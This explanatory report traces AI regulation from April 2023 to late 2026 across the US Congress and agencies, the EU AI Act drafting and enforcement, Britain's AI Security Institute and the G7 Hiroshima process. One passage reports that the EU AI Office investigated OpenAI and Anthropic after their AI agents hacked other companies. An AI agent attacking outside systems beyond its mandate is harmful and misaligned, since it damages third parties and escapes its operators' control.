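On 11 April the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on internet policy, asked the public how audits, assessments and certification could make AI systems trustworthy. It asked who should test the systems, against what standard, and with what access to the model and its data, all questions that Schumer's framework left open. The NTIA received more than 1,400 comments. In March 2024 it recommended that the government require independent audits of high-risk AI systems, but it could not impose them itself.

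The joint statement of 25 April had more immediate weight, although it created no new duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the civil rights division of the Justice Department issued it. These agencies enforce laws on unfair business practices, credit, employment and discrimination, and they declared that those laws apply to automated systems as they do to human decisions. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, must give the applicant its specific reasons, however complex its model is. The agencies identified three sources of unlawful bias: unrepresentative data, opaque models, and developers who do not know how customers will use their systems.

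This approach works where someone has suffered a familiar kind of harm, such as a refused loan or a lost job, but it does not require anyone to test a model before release. It also depends on the agencies' willingness to act. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which concern neutral-looking rules that disadvantage a protected group. Many complaints about biased algorithms are of this type. The statutes did not change, and the FTC still applies its general powers to AI. In July 2026, according to Merits & Tree, it published a draft policy statement on the manipulation of AI systems' output.

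### From the framework to the bills of 2026

Schumer relaunched his plan on 21 June 2023 as the SAFE Innovation framework, whose initials stood for security, accountability, foundations and "explain". It was broader than the April version but omitted that version's central proposal, independent tests before every release. From September to December he held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed meetings at which senators heard from technology executives, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024 he and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published a roadmap based on the forums. It called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI, and for committees to develop a way to determine when an evaluation before release should be mandatory.

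No comprehensive bill followed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) list failed proposals on election deepfakes, political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data, all of which had bipartisan support. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the closed forums, which they argue left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals. They are not neutral, having objected to the format in June 2023. The Senate also held public hearings on AI that year, including one in May at which Sam Altman testified. Secrecy may have lost the effort some public support, but the lack of a bill to build support around seems a more direct cause of its failure.

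Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Schumer became minority leader. The federal government had come closest to his testing proposal in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Congress did pass a narrower law in April 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and Trump signed it in May.

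Congress then debated whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The idea returned in softer forms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that went further. It combined an override of state laws with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. That power would fill the largest gap in Schumer's framework, which stated no consequence for failing a test.

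As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on AI. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Schumer's record on AI has become an issue in his contest with Chris Van Hollen to lead the new Senate majority. In an open letter to both men, the Democratic senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan from the first day, including support for outside evaluation of AI and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. Van Hollen replied with a programme that includes mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, as well as Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority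 in both chambers to override a veto.

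## The European Parliament, Britain and the G7, 13 to 30 April

### The European Parliament

When Schumer announced his framework on 13 April, the European Parliament's negotiators had been working on the AI Act for about a year and hoped to vote within two weeks. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not address systems without a fixed purpose, and ChatGPT had made it urgent to fill that gap. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported the same day that the negotiators rejected the moratorium proposed in the pause letter and preferred to write rules for the largest models into the bill.

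By 14 April they had a negotiating text, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), which the news service Table.Media published. It contained a new Article 28b on "foundational models", and some of it was stricter than anything the Parliament later adopted. Before a business customer could use a model, the provider would have had to collect a copy of an identity document and a written promise to obey EU law. The provider would then have had to check random samples of what customers did with the model. A planned EU AI Office would also have kept a record of "large training runs", those above a very high threshold of computing power to be set in later guidelines.

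Three days later, 12 of the European Parliament's 705 members published an open letter, which they headed a call to action from the Parliament. They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the national conservatives, and included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were steering the AI Act. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the act, and asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a world summit on very powerful AI. They agreed with the pause letter that the technology needed political attention but distanced themselves from its "more alarmist statements", without specifying which. Article 28b already existed in draft, so the negotiators had largely settled on this approach to foundation models before the letter appeared.

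They had not settled the wording. On 19 April a meeting meant to confirm an agreement turned into a technical discussion of general-purpose AI, according to Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023), and the committee vote planned for 26 April was postponed. Some members favoured a separate law, Mangin reported in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*. This would have allowed more time for a difficult subject, but only the Commission can formally propose a law, and the Parliament faced elections in June 2024.

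The political groups reached their provisional deal on 27 April. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes bargaining until the last moment, mostly over surveillance. The centre-right European People's Party secured the removal of a proposed ban on AI for general monitoring of private communications, and in exchange accepted tighter limits on biometric identification. The rules for foundation models changed little in the final round. Negotiators added a requirement that companies design generative models in accordance with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. This was probably meant to balance the duty to prevent illegal output, since a cautious company can meet that duty by blocking far too much.

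Copyright had been more contentious. Some committee members first wanted to ban the use of copyrighted material to train generative models, according to a source quoted in Mukherjee and Foo's *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*. The negotiators dropped the ban and instead required disclosure, which was already in the draft of 14 April. A ban would have excluded most recent writing on the web, which is under copyright. It would also have clashed with existing EU law, which lets companies mine lawfully accessible text unless the rights holder objects.

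The Parliament had not published any of these drafts, so people outside the negotiations knew them only through the press until 11 May. That day, two committees adopted their text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

The law firm Fieldfisher (2023) compares the committee text's two definitions. The definition of a foundation model closely follows Stanford's from 2021 and adds that the model is "designed for generality of output". General-purpose AI is the wider term and covers any AI system that people can use in, or adapt to, many applications it was not specifically designed for. GPT-4 is thus a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose system built on it. The April draft had blurred this distinction by defining a foundational model as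 an "AI system", and Euractiv counted ChatGPT among the foundation models. The correction in May mattered in practice because a duty attached to the model binds its maker before anybody has built a product.

The law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023) quotes the duties article by article, and Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023) gives the fines. Neither Inside Privacy nor Fieldfisher lists the customer checks of 14 April. The right-hand column shows what happened to each duty in the final law.

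| Subject | Committee text, May 2023 | AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | All providers must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Training data | Examine the sources and possible biases | Describe the data and their origin in technical documentation |
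| Energy | Follow standards for reducing consumption | State known or estimated consumption |
| Companies building on the model | Give them documentation and clear instructions | Give them documentation |
| Registration | Enter every foundation model in an EU database | Notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Copyright | For generative AI, publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of all training content |
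| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of annual turnover |

If a company in Lyon used GPT-4 to build a program that ranks job applicants, the Parliament's text would require the company to meet the high-risk requirements for its program, because recruitment is a high-risk use. OpenAI would have to meet Article 28b for GPT-4 even if nobody ever used the model for recruitment. It would also have to give the company enough documentation to comply. The Council's 2022 version had made a provider's duties depend on whether someone might put its system to a high-risk use, whereas the Parliament attached them to the model itself, which is simpler to apply to a model like GPT-4.

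Fieldfisher found the duties, such as "appropriate" data governance, so vague that a regulator might struggle to prove a violation. It also said that models such as GPT-3 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the text had been in force. These points are in tension, since a rule too vague to enforce is unlikely to remove models from the market so quickly.

Researchers at Stanford University tried to measure how far actual practice was from the draft. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) found 22 requirements for foundation models in the Parliament's text and chose the 12 that an outsider could check from public information. They scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. Two of the researchers scored every provider separately, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's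 kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the whole team then settled the differences.

The open model BLOOM came first with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 had 27, GPT-4 had 25 and Meta's LLaMA had 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) lists the lowest scores, 7 for Anthropic and 5 for the German company Aleph Alpha. Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk reduction and testing. Openly released models did well on disclosing data and computing power, for which the research group EleutherAI got 19 points out of 20. Closed models did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 got 11 out of 12, because a company that runs its own service can keep track of it.

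These figures describe June 2023 and mostly measure what companies published, so a company that tested its model thoroughly but kept the results private would have scored badly. Bommasani and colleagues argued that compliance was within reach, because a provider that matched the better of OpenAI and BLOOM's makers on each requirement would have scored 42 points. This is convincing for disclosure, but it is much weaker evidence about the ten requirements they left out, which they acknowledged included some of the most substantive.

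### What became of the Parliament's rules

The Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. A few weeks earlier, France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct. The compromise kept binding rules but divided them into two levels, and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers must meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some exemptions for open models. Only models with systemic risk need a risk assessment, and the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The April draft had required only record-keeping for "large training runs", but the amount of computation used in training became the main criterion separating the two levels.

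Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) credits the Parliament with bringing foundation models into the Act. The Council had earlier proposed duties for general-purpose systems, but the final Act is closer to the Parliament's design because its duties apply to a model regardless of its use. The greatest loss from the Parliament's version was the general duty to reduce risks, which does not apply to most models under the final Act.

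The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrections and impose the fines in the table (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

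After incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls a recall the strongest measure in the AI Act. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such conduct, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

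Meanwhile the EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were part of the Act from the beginning. They would have applied from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new dates became law on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment program in Lyon, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives late technical standards and the cost of compliance as the main reasons for the delay. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market also had until 2 December 2026 to start marking artificial content.

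The delay leaves the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact, so the chapter that negotiators were still rewriting in April 2023 is enforceable well before the high-risk rules that the Commission had proposed two years earlier. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

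### Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce

In Britain, which was not writing an AI law, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April, three days before the Parliament's deal. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* called this "initial start-up funding" and gave no total. The taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, a small group led by an outside investor, which had bought Covid vaccines quickly and outside the usual departmental routine. The new body would likewise report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

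The announcement had three aims. The first was to give Britain "sovereign" access to foundation models, so that it would not depend entirely on foreign companies. The second was to encourage adoption, especially in health care and schools. The third was safety and reliability, which Donelan called the greatest capability Britain could develop. The taskforce was to spend its money on infrastructure for foundation models and on public procurement, with the first pilots in public services expected within six months. Although safety was one of the aims, the announcement set aside no specific sum for testing whether models were dangerous.

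£100 million would also not have gone far towards building a British rival to GPT-4. The government had separately promised about £900 million for a very large supercomputer and a national pool of computing power for AI research, and the taskforce was to help direct that spending. A later government shelved the supercomputer in August 2024 and revived it in 2025.

The taskforce's emphasis changed within eight weeks. On 18 June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus, in preparation for a world summit on AI safety that Britain would host that autumn. AI companies had also promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. That promise probably shaped the taskforce more than its original budget did,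 since few other public bodies could examine such models from the inside.

The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute in November, during the summit at Bletchley Park. Policy staff in the science department took over the work on public services and national capability, so the institute kept only the third of the original aims. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security.

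The AI Security Institute is now a research directorate of the science department. It recently found that leading open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. It has also published a large study of how chatbots persuade people and extended its partnership with Google DeepMind. The government still has much the same mix of aims as in April 2023. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, presents a package to spread the opportunities of AI across the country, help British AI companies grow and keep the country safe from threats.

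The institute is not a regulator, and the access companies promised in 2023 was voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access and fine a company that refuses. Companies may show researchers more than they would show an authority that can punish them, and the voluntary arrangement let Britain start testing years before the EU could enforce anything. But an institute that needs the companies' goodwill is badly placed to confront them. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as following a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

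### The G7 in Takasaki

The digital ministers of the G7 met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April, with the EU also taking part. The participating governments disagreed about whether AI needed new laws at all. AI was one of six subjects, alongside matters such as undersea cables and data flows across borders. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which has no legal force, the ministers agreed that AI policy should be "risk-based and forward-looking" and should preserve "an open and enabling environment" for developers. They also recognised the need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term", and planned further talks that could cover copyright, transparency and disinformation.

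Their main concern was making the members' systems of AI governance interoperable, meaning that the rules could differ but the tools used to meet them (risk assessments, audits, technical standards) would be compatible. A Canadian company that had tested its software for bias under the American NIST framework could then reuse the results in Europe, if both sides accepted the same standard for the test. It would still have to obey European law, but it would not have to prove the same thing twice by different methods.

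The fifth annex, a G7 action plan, was supposed to bring this about. The members agreed to raise awareness of international AI standards, help companies and others take part in writing them, and encourage their adoption. They also planned to hold a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification, and to involve developing countries more. They would work with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on ways to measure trustworthy AI. The annex set no budget or deadline. It also did not commit members to accept each other's assessments, so the Canadian company would still have had to test twice.

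The G7 members' approaches differed too much for common rules. The EU was about to put binding duties into law, Britain had just decided against legislating, and the United States had voluntary guidance. Japan, which chaired the meeting, wanted the G7 to support "agile or flexible governance" over "catch-all regulation", in the words of its industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, quoted in Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). In their declaration, the ministers accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". Interoperability let each government keep its own approach, and "risk-based" could describe both a European statute and a Japanese guideline. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, still told Reuters that the meeting showed the EU was "definitely not alone".

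On 20 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, adopted the ministers' action plan and set up the Hiroshima AI Process for talks on generative AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 declaration including Action Plan for promoting global interoperability*. The process produced a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, which the G7 published on 30 October. The code's 11 actions include testing models before and after release, publishing their capabilities and limits, protecting them from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Much of this resembles the duties the Parliament had agreed on in the spring, but the code is voluntary.

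In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme under which companies answer a common questionnaire on how they apply the code. It published the first 20 reports that April. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several large Japanese companies, including NTT and Fujitsu, took part. That is good participation for a scheme without penalties, although 20 organisations are a small part of the industry. The reports make it easier to compare what companies say about their testing, which is roughly the kind of tool the ministers had in mind in Takasaki. However, companies write the reports themselves, and the OECD does not test the models to verify them.
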